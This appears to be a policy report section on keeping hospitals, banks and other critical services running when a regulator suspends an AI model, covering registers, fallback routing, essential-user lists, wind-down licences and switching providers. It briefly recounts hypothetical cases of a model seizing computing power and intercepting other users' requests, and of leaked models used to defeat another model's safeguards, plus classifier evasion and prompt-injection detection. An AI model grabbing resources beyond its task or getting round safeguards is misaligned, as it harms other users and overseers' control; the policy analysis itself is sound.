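Britain has some of the best public data on how much financial firms rely on outside AI suppliers. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarised by the Financial Stability Board, found that outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often made up 44% of all those named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material to their business. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board thought that financial firms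 made limited use of generative AI in critical work. Few banks may have resembled the one in the example then, but the British data are now two years old and AI has improved a great deal since.

The Financial Stability Board also suggests data that authorities could collect next, including registers of critical AI services, the number of these services that depend on one supplier or a group of connected suppliers, and estimates of the cost and time of switching. An AI developer's living will could supply much of this data, because its register would record the supplier, the replacement and the switching time for each critical service.

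Another suggestion is to use public rankings to compare the price and performance of widely used models. This takes little work, but it could make models look easier to replace than they are. Two models with the same score may format a discharge letter differently or flag different payments as suspicious, so a vendor would still have to test the new one. The board notes that cloud companies increasingly combine chips, computing and models in one package, which can also make it harder to switch just one of them.

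### Why the map is hard to draw

A developer knows which companies pay it. For the discharge letters, that is the cloud company, which is two steps away from the hospital. Tracing the chain from the hospital is no easier. Rhys Williams told MPs that the living wills for British contractors go down only "a couple of tiers". For a hospital, the first tier is the software vendor and the second is the cloud company, so a plan of that depth would stop one tier short of the developer.

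This has already caused trouble with UKCloud, which provided secure cloud services to several government departments and went into liquidation in 2022. It was four tiers down in the supply chain, where the officials who manage contracts could not see it. Rhys Williams thought a database of every subcontractor, covering about 10,000 contracts, would be extremely expensive and still inaccurate, because someone would have to update it every day.

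An AI register would go out of date even faster. A vendor can change models overnight by editing a line of code, or send easy requests to one model and hard ones to another. If its software automatically requests the newest version, the vendor may not know which model answered. A contract could require vendors to tell critical customers about such changes. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to track, since a firm can often use them without a contract. Missing them from the register matters less here, because downloaded copies keep working when the developer's own service stops.

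Sometimes nobody realises that a product is critical. In 2021 high energy prices led Britain's largest producer of carbon dioxide to halt production, and the government had to pay to avoid a shortage. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that they had not understood how much depended on the company, even though the food industry had asked the government to pay more attention to the supply after a shortage in 2018. The competition authority had studied the fertiliser market and seen little risk in a monopoly, because importing fertiliser was easy. But the carbon dioxide was a by-product of making fertiliser, and when energy prices rose, European factories stopped at the same time as the British ones. An AI model's importance could be similarly obscure, for instance if a hospital's supply of drugs turned out to depend on a minor program that reads delivery notes.

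A list of customers can't show how far an agent has got through a task when the suspension order arrives. The register might record that a bank uses an agent to process refunds, but not that the agent has sent 3,000 of 5,000 payments. To track this, the bank would need a running log, stored outside the developer's systems, of each agent's last completed step and whether someone can undo it. The register could record where the log is and who can read it.

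A map can be useful without being complete. Regulators could ask hospitals and banks to trace their most critical services down towards the model, and developers and resellers to trace their largest accounts up towards the user. Officials could then investigate any mismatches between the two lists. Limiting the register to gold and silver services would also keep it manageable. The British scheme does this, and lets suppliers group small contracts with the same public body unless one of them is critical.

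### Whether such plans have worked

The British plans have had only partial tests. Interserve, another large contractor, helped pilot living wills before it went into administration in March 2019. According to the Institute for Government (2019), the plans weren't needed because Interserve had arranged a sale in advance and its business carried on under new owners. A minister told Parliament that schools were still being cleaned and roads repaired, and that the company had carried out its own contingency plan (ACE's *Interserve administration will not affect delivery of public services government says*).

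UKCloud is closer to the AI case. Each department named one person to handle the problem, which Rhys Williams said worked extremely well. He put the cost to the government at £15 million or £16 million, far less than letting the service break and then restarting it. But officials had to set up those contacts during the emergency, and he warned that the list would need updating as people changed jobs.

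The construction company ISG collapsed in September 2024 with about 69 government contracts worth at least £1.84 billion (Dunton, 2024, *Departments scramble to deal with collapse of construction giant ISG*). A government spokesperson said departments had put "detailed contingency plans" into effect and were making building sites safe (Building). Even so, some prison projects faced delays of up to 18 months (Construction Management, *ISG collapse to delay prison projects by up to 18 months*). The plans may have prevented accidents and theft, but departments still couldn't quickly replace the builder. A developer's living will would likewise fail to provide a quick replacement if the models it named had too little spare capacity.

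Carillion's collapse is a reason not to overrate living wills. The company had none, but most of its services continued because the government was willing to pay for them. The National Audit Office recorded a loss of £150 million, but Rhys Williams told MPs that this was a cap and that the final bill might be about £40 million. He had expected a rescue to begin with £600 million.

It is unclear how much the plans have contributed. The National Audit Office found that departments had often lacked contingency plans and had to improvise. It also found no sign that the government evaluated its interventions in failing companies more openly than its other spending. But the scheme is still in place, and the UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)* (2025), a standard contract clause, refers to the 2021 guidance.

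That guidance suggests spot tests for the most critical contracts. A department can check a sample of the supplier's contract list against its own records, ask the supplier to rehearse its continuity plan, or demand the emergency exit information and see whether it arrives on time. An AI developer could go further at little cost by blocking a volunteer hospital's requests at an agreed hour, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the letters took to start again.

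## Which services may continue, and on which model

A continuity plan for AI has to decide which uses of a suspended model are safe enough to keep, and which model should serve them. A bank's living will can ignore these questions because the payments it keeps running were not the problem, whereas a suspended model may be. If officials distrust the model's answers, a bank that keeps using it to screen payments may get wrong ones. If they fear that attackers are misusing the model, those attackers could gain access through an account left open for a hospital.

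The threshold for suspending a model extends to this choice. Suppose again that a suspension would cost 8 in disruption and that the danger, if real, would cost 100. Officials put the chance that it is real at 10%, so they suspend the model. They could still let hospitals and banks keep some access, which would avoid 6 of the 8. If that access left a fifth of the danger in place, it would add an expected harm of 10% × 20, or 2, and would be worth allowing. If attackers could easily break into the hospitals' accounts, four-fifths of the danger might remain. The expected harm would then be 8, more than the exemption saves. If R is the harm that the continued service could still do, an exemption makes sense when

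disruption avoided > p × R

These numbers are illustrative. In practice, R depends largely on why officials suspended the model.

### What each reason allows

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the proposed Kill Switch Act makes which services may continue depend on the reason for an order, and nobody appears to have published a scheme that does. The table below is an inference from where the danger lies in each case.

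| Reason for the suspension | Where the danger lies | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Company misconduct, such as missing incident reports | In how the company behaves, and not necessarily in the model | The same model for existing customers, under outside supervision |
| One capability that people can misuse, such as finding software flaws | In one kind of request, from a few users | The same model without that capability, or with those requests sent to a weaker model; failing that, an earlier model |
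| Untrustworthy behaviour by the model, such as deception | In any answer, to any user | Nothing on that model; an earlier one only after tests for the same fault; otherwise another developer's model or manual work |
| Stolen weights | Mainly in the thief's copy, which a suspension can't reach | Usually the normal service, after a pause if the developer needs one to close the breach |
| A legal dispute, such as one over contract terms | Seldom in another month of use | The same model until a fixed date |

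Misconduct by a developer is a mild case only if the evidence that its model is safe is sound. A developer that files incident reports late may still have a safe model. If it falsified its safety tests, nobody knows how the model behaves, and officials should treat the model as untrustworthy until someone outside the company has tested it.

A theft of weights does not by itself call for a complete stop, because stopping the developer's service would take the model away from everyone except the thief. But the theft can make that service more dangerous, because the thief can study the copy at leisure and find ways around the safeguards on the public version. Continued service is usually easier to justify in a legal dispute, unless the dispute is about privacy and every request exposes someone's personal data.

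If officials have to act before they know the cause, the cautious course is to treat the model as untrustworthy and relax the restrictions as evidence comes in. But customers can't plan without knowing what kind of problem they face. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no details, so a hospital could not tell whether the company's older models were safe to switch to or might be suspended next. Officials could name the type of danger in an order even when the evidence is secret.

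### The framework of 2023

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, described most of these tools nearly three years before the Fable 5 suspension. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies plan in advance how to handle a break-in, and asked what a developer should have ready in case a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Their framework covers only models that the developer or a partner serves, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. They sort the possible restrictions into five groups:

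- restricting users, either by blocking some or by keeping only those on a list
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing capabilities or features
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down

Under this framework, developers and their safety-critical customers should agree on a fallback before an emergency and write it into their contracts. The fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues also warn developers against guaranteeing a minimum uptime without an exception for emergencies, because the guarantee would create pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

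O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built it into their own products. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. The Fable 5 suspension also came after three days, so it did not test that fear.

Some of the restrictions have since become ordinary product features, such as Fable 5's limits on certain requests and Mythos 5's limits on who could use it. The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to impose some of them. Emergency planning seems to have advanced less. The list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 came two weeks into the June suspension, so it helped end it but did not reduce the disruption at the start.

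### An earlier model, or a reduced one

The simplest fallback is to send everyone back to an earlier model, as Anthropic's customers could do in June. This keeps most of a service working if the vendor has recently tested its product on that model. It works less well if the earlier model has the same fault.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented emergency. A new model has been public for a week when one running copy, which a user has asked to develop an antiviral drug, starts taking computing power from other copies. It intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests get answers unrelated to the question. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small list of essential users.

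The list protects those users' access but doesn't fix the fault, so they keep getting the corrupted answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down on their own authority. Tests later show that the model itself was responsible. The developer then withholds its earlier models too, until it has checked whether they could do the same.

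Protecting the most important services first can be a mistake, depending on the danger. A hospital should be among the last to lose access if the danger is misuse by outsiders, but among the first to stop using the model if the model's own answers are unreliable, because a wrong answer there does the most damage. In the hypothetical case, a bank's program might even read an irrelevant paragraph about viruses as a sign that a payment was clean.

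Models in the same family can show similar levels of misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse, similar to that of Opus 4.8. But if someone later found a serious fault in Mythos 5 that those tests had missed, the similar score would be no evidence that Opus 4.8 was free of it.

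An older model can also be easier to misuse, even though it is less capable. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block hacking requests. Moving customers back to a model of that age would reduce what an attacker could achieve, but it would also remove that protection.

The developer could instead keep the current model and remove what makes it dangerous, for example by retraining it. Retraining preserves the most if it works, but O'Brien and colleagues caution that a common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. Retraining also takes time, and the developer has to check that it has not caused new faults.

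A quicker way is to restrict the model's tools and settings. The developer can stop it from browsing the web, operating other software or working for long without supervision. A bank could then keep using a model to flag suspicious transfers while its staff decide which to release. But some limits would break existing products. If the developer reduced the amount of text the model could read at once, a vendor's program that reads patients' notes would fail on any that exceeded the new limit.

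The same ability can also be both useful and dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model without knowledge of toxicology would be less useful to a poisoner, but also to a doctor treating an overdose.

### Sending only risky requests elsewhere

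A developer can send some requests to a weaker model and let the original model answer the rest, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. At launch, classifiers screened requests to Fable 5 for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When they flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic built this routing so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, not to prepare for a suspension.

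If the danger lies in one kind of request, routing those requests to a fallback model preserves more of the service than the other tools do. In Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But routing depends on classifiers, and the stated problem in June was a way to get around them. Customers could not rely on routing during the suspension because it first needed repair, which Anthropic did with a better classifier.

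Routing also catches many harmless requests, partly because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 99% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and 19,998 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one. These rates are illustrative, but any classifier used to detect something rare has this problem.

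Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin." Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only this margin, not the dangerous material. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

The cost depended heavily on the subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers in June:

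- Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, recorded a rate of about 35%.
- Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

In an anonymous test, seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small, but its pattern agrees with the Vals AI result. The software engineer Addy Osmani's request about a statistics calculator for clinical trials was sent to Opus. A marketing company might hardly have noticed the routing, but a hospital could have been moved to the weaker model for much of its work.

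A rerouted request still gets an answer, so what the user loses is the difference in quality between the two models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. For these questions, having a fallback mattered far more than which of the two models answered. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks that switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lost.

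Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier. In August it reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and said that clinicians would get more help from Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. By the autumn, the replacement model depended on the type of risk. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the newer Opus 5 for biology requests and Opus 4.8 for hacking. A later model, Fable 5.1, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

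The hospital's vendor would have more to do than someone using Anthropic's own apps, which switch models automatically. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a program calling the model directly must request the fallback every time. If a programmer leaves that setting off a "try again" button, a request blocked there will return a refusal. The refusal comes with the web status code for success, so software that checks only for error codes might save an empty letter. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a patient's notes could trigger a block even if the doctor's instruction was harmless.

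At launch, Anthropic's automatic fallback did not work through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, so vendors on those cloud services had to add their own. A fallback also doesn't guarantee an answer. According to Bricken and colleagues, the customer still got a refusal if Opus 4.8 was overloaded or the customer had used up its allowance. Such refusals would be most likely during a suspension, when everyone moves to the fallback model at once.

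### Who stays on the list

An essential-user list names in advance the users who keep some access during a suspension. No other tool lets critical services keep sending every kind of request to the exact model they have tested. In O'Brien and colleagues' first hypothetical case, criminals and political groups use a model to run large numbers of agents. The developer limits how many requests each customer can make, but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies. The list works here because the danger comes from outsiders who need a lot of access and are easy to tell apart from the approved users.

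A developer may need to cut off even approved customers if attackers could take over their accounts. In another of their cases, a rival's powerful model has leaked, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the safeguards on the developer's own model, which then gives out dangerous information, including a method for making rabies spread through the air. The developer decides against keeping service for approved customers, because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those accounts and continue the attack. It shuts off everyone and helps customers move to simpler systems or human staff, starting with safety-critical ones.

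Anthropic chose the organisations with access to Mythos 5 because it trusted them with a dangerous capability. An essential-user list, by contrast, would include a hospital because patients need it, even if its computer security is weak. Officials would have to consider both the need for a service and its security. A hospital with poor security might keep access to a fallback model but not the suspended one, or keep the suspended one only for short requests from a known machine.

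The developer also has to identify the hospital. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easy to identify, but users of products built on a model are harder to identify. If the developer exempts a vendor's account, it exempts every customer of that vendor, including any marketing firms. The vendor could prevent this by giving each critical customer a separate account, and the register in a living will could record these accounts. These last two measures are inferences, not part of the 2023 framework.

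Access for listed services needs an expiry date. American officials let some drugs from banned factories keep arriving for years under exemptions with no fixed end. A listed hospital would likewise have little reason to switch to an alternative if its access were open-ended.

### Two American wind-downs

A wind-down licence lets a prohibited service continue for a limited time so that users can leave it. The whole service stays available during that time, but the danger also remains. Neither the AI Act's withdrawal power nor the Kill Switch Act provides for such a licence, but the US Commerce Department has allowed wind-downs in two other technology bans, with very different results.

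Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold antivirus software to American homes and businesses. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned the software because the Russian government could use it to steal data or plant malicious code. Kaspersky could make no new agreements with US customers from 20 July, but could keep serving existing ones until 29 September, about 100 days after the announcement.

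During those days the company could keep updating its software and running a network that collected data from users' computers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) identifies as the two main routes for an attack. Kaspersky had offered safeguards, but the bureau rejected them because none fully removed the risk. The bureau's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* explains that the bureau accepted that risk for another 100 days because many people relied on the software for protection and needed time to find a replacement.

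The Justice Department had asked for the review in August 2021, almost three years before the ban, so the wind-down lengthened the period of exposure by only about a tenth. That made the delay easier to accept. It would have been much harder to justify if officials had expected an attack within days. A hostile government also learns from an announced end date how long it has left to use its access.

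The second ban concerned Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from exporting to listed organisations without a licence. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence that let those firms keep supporting Huawei networks and phones already in use.

That licence was due to expire on 19 August 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) moved the date to 18 November, and further extensions followed. One lasted 45 days and was meant to keep rural networks running, according to Converge Digest. The licence was first issued for three months but lasted almost fifteen, lapsing on 13 August 2020.

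| | Kaspersky | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the permission | A delay written into the ban | A separate licence that officials could renew |
| First end date | 29 September 2024 | 19 August 2019 |
| Actual end date | 29 September 2024 | 13 August 2020 |
| New dependence | No new agreements from 20 July 2024 | No support for equipment newer than 16 May 2019 |
| What remained allowed | Training, consulting and threat reports | Security research and reporting of vulnerabilities |

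### What a fixed end date changes

A renewable licence makes officials decide again at every deadline whether to cut people off. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) describes the comments the department requested in early 2020 on extending Huawei's licence. All thirteen from companies and trade associations supported keeping it, and many commenters wanted it made permanent or extended for longer. The twelve from individuals and anonymous writers were hostile to it. The businesses could describe in detail what they would lose, while the risk from Huawei was spread across everyone who used a network.

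A fixed date makes someone who wants more time argue for a change, and it gives users a stronger reason to prepare. Suppose that leaving a supplier costs a company 10, being cut off unprepared costs it 50, and q is the chance that the deadline will hold. If leaving might never become necessary, preparing pays only when

10 < q × 50

so the company should prepare if it thinks q is above 20%. Each extension gives it grounds to lower that estimate. Unprepared companies then make the next cut-off more damaging, and officials have a better reason to extend again. A year after the Huawei ban, the department was still telling companies to work out what losing the licence would cost them, "if they had not done so already".

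Short extensions were inconvenient even for companies that wanted to comply. Businesses said a permanent but revocable licence would make planning easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that repeated short extensions placed "unneeded burdens" on industry and government, but it ended the licence and kept only the permission for security research.

The difference between the two cases is due partly to the dates and partly to how hard each product was to replace. A company can replace antivirus software by installing another product. Rural American carriers had to buy and install new hardware to replace Huawei's equipment, which was in the networks of as many as a quarter of them, by one trade association's estimate. Congress authorised $1 billion to help them only in February 2020, nine months after the ban. A firm deadline in August 2019 might have cut off rural customers. When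 the licence lapsed, The Nation Thailand's *License allowing some trade with Huawei expires* (2020) reported that the lapse could still complicate the work of some rural networks.

A deadline is therefore credible only if users can meet it. For AI, officials could set it from the replacement times in a living will, such as the two weeks a bank needed to connect and test another model in the earlier example. Changing models doesn't require new masts or cables, so most AI services are probably closer to the Kaspersky case. But the cutoff would be more abrupt, because a model on a developer's servers stops working once the developer switches it off. Kaspersky's customers could keep running the software without updates, at what Dark Reading's *Kaspersky's US Customers Face Tight Deadline Following Govt. Ban* (2024) called considerable risk.

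Both bans limited new dependence while existing dependence declined, and an AI order could do the same by closing the model to new customers on the first day. An exception for security research, like the one in the Huawei case, would also be useful. After every hospital and bank has left a suspended model, a few researchers may still need access to find out what was wrong with it and whether its replacements have the same fault.

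## Moving users to another provider or back to manual work

A hospital that has to leave a suspended model needs a replacement that works with its software, from a provider with enough computing power to serve the hospital. The hospital and its vendor can test compatibility in advance, but they can't ensure capacity on their own because thousands of other customers may be leaving the same developer on the same day. Moving to an older model from the same developer reduces both problems, but the suspension order may cover that model too.

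### What a new model breaks

Even when switching models takes one line of code, the rest of the product may depend on the old model in undocumented ways.

| Part of the product | Why it may stop working | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request | Models react differently to the same wording | Test the old prompt and rewrite it if necessary |
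| Tool calls, the model's requests for other software to act, such as looking up a blood test | Developers use different formats, and models differ in when they call a tool | Translate the formats and test each tool |
| Output format | The program expects a fixed layout, and one missing label can stop it | Add examples to the prompt and check replies automatically |
| Fine-tuned version, a model with extra training on the customer's examples | The training changed one model's weights and doesn't transfer to another | Repeat the training, if the vendor kept the examples |
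| Stored embeddings, lists of numbers that represent documents so that software can search them by meaning | Numbers from different models aren't comparable | Process every document again |
| Safety tests | The results describe the old model | Repeat them |
| Regulatory validation | An approval may cover only one version | Ask for a new review |

Embeddings usually come from a separate, smaller model. If an order covers only the model that writes the letters, the hospital's search keeps working. If all the developer's models stop, the hospital still has its stored embeddings but can't turn a doctor's new question into numbers that can be compared with them. It has to process its whole archive again with another model, unless it has kept a second set of embeddings ready.

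### A planned move

Verint, which sells customer-service software, has published a detailed account of replacing Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model close to retirement, in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*). Verint's suppliers retire models about once a year, so the company wanted a method it could reuse.

Eleven models passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Two failed because they could not reliably produce the layout the program needed. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding examples to the prompt quickly fixed it. The team dropped three more models because it could not be confident they were more accurate than the old one, and another because it was too slow.

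Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. It answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, by about 10 percentage points on the company's own questions and 6 on a public test. The team also tried three ways of rewriting the prompt for another finalist, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but none was clearly better than the prompt written for the old model.

Testing was harder than rewriting. Checking answers by hand is slow, so the team used an AI grader and corrected for its mistakes. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted about 90.5% of right answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If c is the share of answers that are really correct, the share the grader accepts is

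a = 0.905c + 0.375(1 − c)

which gives

c = (a − 0.375) / 0.53

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of the old model's answers and 75% of the new one's. The true rates are then about 80% and 71%, so an apparent loss of 5 points is really a loss of more than 9. Casey and colleagues used a fuller version of this correction that also allows for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. A vendor that switched models in a hurry during a suspension and relied on the raw scores would underestimate the drop in quality.

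Verint's experience is encouraging, but the company had advance notice and was replacing an old, small model with newer ones. A bank forced off one of the best models available might have to accept a weaker one.

### What the experiments found

Other experiments also suggest that average performance usually changes little after a move. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with each model's normal setup. But nearly 10% of the individual answers changed, some for the better and some for the worse, so a bank that switched models could stop different payments.

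Results vary a lot between pairs of models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 transfers of tuned prompts between models that solve chess puzzles. Of these, 31 helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), most shortened prompts worked on other models, but one failed on all five tested.

Results are similarly mixed for agents and long conversations. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests the effect of having a second model take over for the last turn of a conversation. On questions about a passage of text, the largest drop in score was about 0.04, another switch raised the score by about as much, and switching between models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family made almost no difference.

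A seemingly small difference between models can matter more when errors have serious consequences. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that agents kept to their rules under pressure 97.1% of the time with one model and 93.8% with another. Switching from the first to the second lowers compliance by only 3.3 percentage points but more than doubles the rate of rule-breaking, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

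Safety measures can lose much more of their effectiveness in a move to another model. *AEGIS* (2025) describes a prompt tuned to catch prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the text that a model reads. The prompt caught 84% of attacks on the model it was tuned for and 98% on one of Google's models, but only 15% on a smaller model from the same developer as the first. A hospital that sends patients' notes and outside letters to a model would need to repeat this kind of test before putting a new model into use, even if the letters it wrote looked perfect.

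Some lost performance can be recovered. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes a way to move learned personal prompts, which store a user's preferences as numbers, from one model to another. After a chain of moves through five models, the prediction error had fallen slightly, from 0.9348 to 0.9277. These models were open-weight, and a customer of a closed model may not have the access to its internals that these prompts normally require.

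A vendor can find most of these problems early by sending some of its ordinary traffic to a second model all the time. A format failure is much easier to fix in a test than while customers are waiting. Customer-service companies discussed this approach after the Fable 5 suspension, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access, But Not for Everyone*. Many of the executives quoted sell AI services and stand to benefit from it, but the Verint results support the idea.

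### When rivals run out of room

Customers whose systems are fully compatible with another provider may still find that none has the capacity to serve them. Suppose one developer serves 30 of the market's 100 units of demand and has to stop, and its rivals together can take on only 10 more. The remaining 20 units, two-thirds of the displaced work, would have no provider.

Who loses service depends on how rivals ration the 10 units. The table uses illustrative figures to divide the displaced demand into the gold, silver and bronze tiers suggested earlier for a developer's living will.

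| Tier | Displaced demand | Unserved if each tier gets an equal share | Unserved if critical services go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, such as a bank's fraud screening | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Silver, such as discharge letters | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Bronze, such as a marketing tool | 21 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The total shortfall is the same, but in the last column it falls entirely on users who can wait. Without intervention, rival providers would probably favour existing customers and large new contracts. Neither the EU's power to withdraw models nor the proposed Kill Switch Act sets an order of priority, but a government could agree on one with developers in advance. Within each tier, services with no manual fallback should come first, while a bank that already has a second system could wait.

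If the gold and silver services needed more than 10 units, rivals could delay some of their own customers' less urgent work, such as overnight document analysis. Delaying 5% of the 70 units they already serve would free another 3.5 units. Planners should measure spare capacity at the busiest time of day, because a bank that needs to screen payments at noon can't use capacity that is free only at night.

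The suspended developer's chips are another source of capacity. The order stops a model, but the machines that ran it still work and could run a different one. Let f be the share of those chips that somebody restarts, and e the number of requests each can serve compared with before. The shortfall becomes

20 − 30 × f × e

If half the chips run an equally efficient replacement, the shortfall falls from 20 to 5. If the replacement needs twice as much computing for each request, e is one-half, and even restarting every chip leaves a shortfall of 5. Eliminating the shortfall requires f × e to reach two-thirds.

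A cloud company that already hosts several developers' models could probably make this change fastest, because it has the software and contracts. Elsewhere, a rival would have to adapt its model to different chips and put its weights on a competitor's machines. It would have good reason to refuse if the suspension followed a theft of weights from those machines. Theft isn't a concern with an open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

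### Open-weight models as a reserve

A hospital's vendor can run an open-weight model on its own computers or on machines rented from any cloud company with some to spare, and no developer can switch off the downloaded copy. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so for many services cost and preparation are bigger obstacles than quality.

Verint found Qwen3-32B good enough to use as its main model. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimated accuracy of the finalists, but Verint could not get it in three of the four non-US regions it compared. Qwen3-32B was available in all four, counting Verint's self-hosting options, and was in the lowest price band. Verint's task was answering customer-service questions from supplied documents, so this result is weak evidence of how well such a model would do at harder work such as complex coding or diagnosis.

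Larger models cost much more to host. Qwen3-32B's 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, about the size of some of the largest open models, takes up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs at least 13 such chips. Both models need further memory for the text they process. Casey and colleagues report that Verint rejected some candidates because keeping data within a region would have required dedicated machines that cost too much.

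A reserve also costs money while nobody is using it. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, a hospital group would spend about $105,000 a year to keep four chips ready. If it thinks there is a 5% chance of needing them in a given year, they are worth the money only if they would prevent at least $2.1 million of harm when needed. The group could save money by renting chips only after a suspension, but other affected organizations would be trying to do the same, and there might be none left.

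Ten hospitals could share a reserve if their models failed at different times, but a suspension would affect all ten at once. They would need either a larger reserve or an agreement on which work to drop.

Keeping an open-weight model in reserve may also undermine the purpose of the suspension order. Willing lists Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, among the models that Anthropic found could reproduce the demonstration that led to the June 2026 suspension. Officials worried about a capability would gain little if users moved to another model that has it, especially since nobody could recall that model later. Vendors would also have to supply the monitoring and safeguards that the suspended model's developer used to run.

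### What financial firms must already plan for

Regulators already expect banks to plan for losing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Under Article 28, a firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document and test its plan, identify alternatives, and work out how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house. Article 30 requires contracts for these services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps serving the firm.

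These rules cover much of the compatibility problem for a bank that screens payments with an AI model. They apply even if the bank buys the model through another company, and Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that firms must consider their dependence on the developer behind their immediate supplier. But the transition period helps little once a government has forbidden the service.

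In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, expects them to plan for both an orderly exit from a supplier and a "stressed exit" after the supplier fails. The stressed exit is closer to what a suspension would require. Under both sets of rules, each firm still plans for itself. If twenty banks name the same rival developer as their alternative, each plan may pass its test even though the rival can serve only five of them. Supervisors could catch this by adding up the demand across plans, but neither set of rules appears to require that for AI models.

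The EU and Britain also supervise some suppliers directly. As of early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for this supervision.

| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 19, all in November 2025 | Nine: four in July 2026 and five in November |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three companies, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg |
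| Specialist AI developers | None | None |
| Main effect | Supervisors can inspect, demand information, make recommendations and, in some cases, impose penalties | Suppliers must manage risks to important services and report to regulators, who can take enforcement action |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and resell others', so designating them as critical third parties covers part of the AI supply chain. In Britain, designation applies only to specific services that matter to the whole financial system (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

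At a conference in Paris on 2 December, European officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation. Marc Andries, who helps run the EU's oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but Business Quarter reports no timetable. In January, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. With less than a month left, the government had designated the cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

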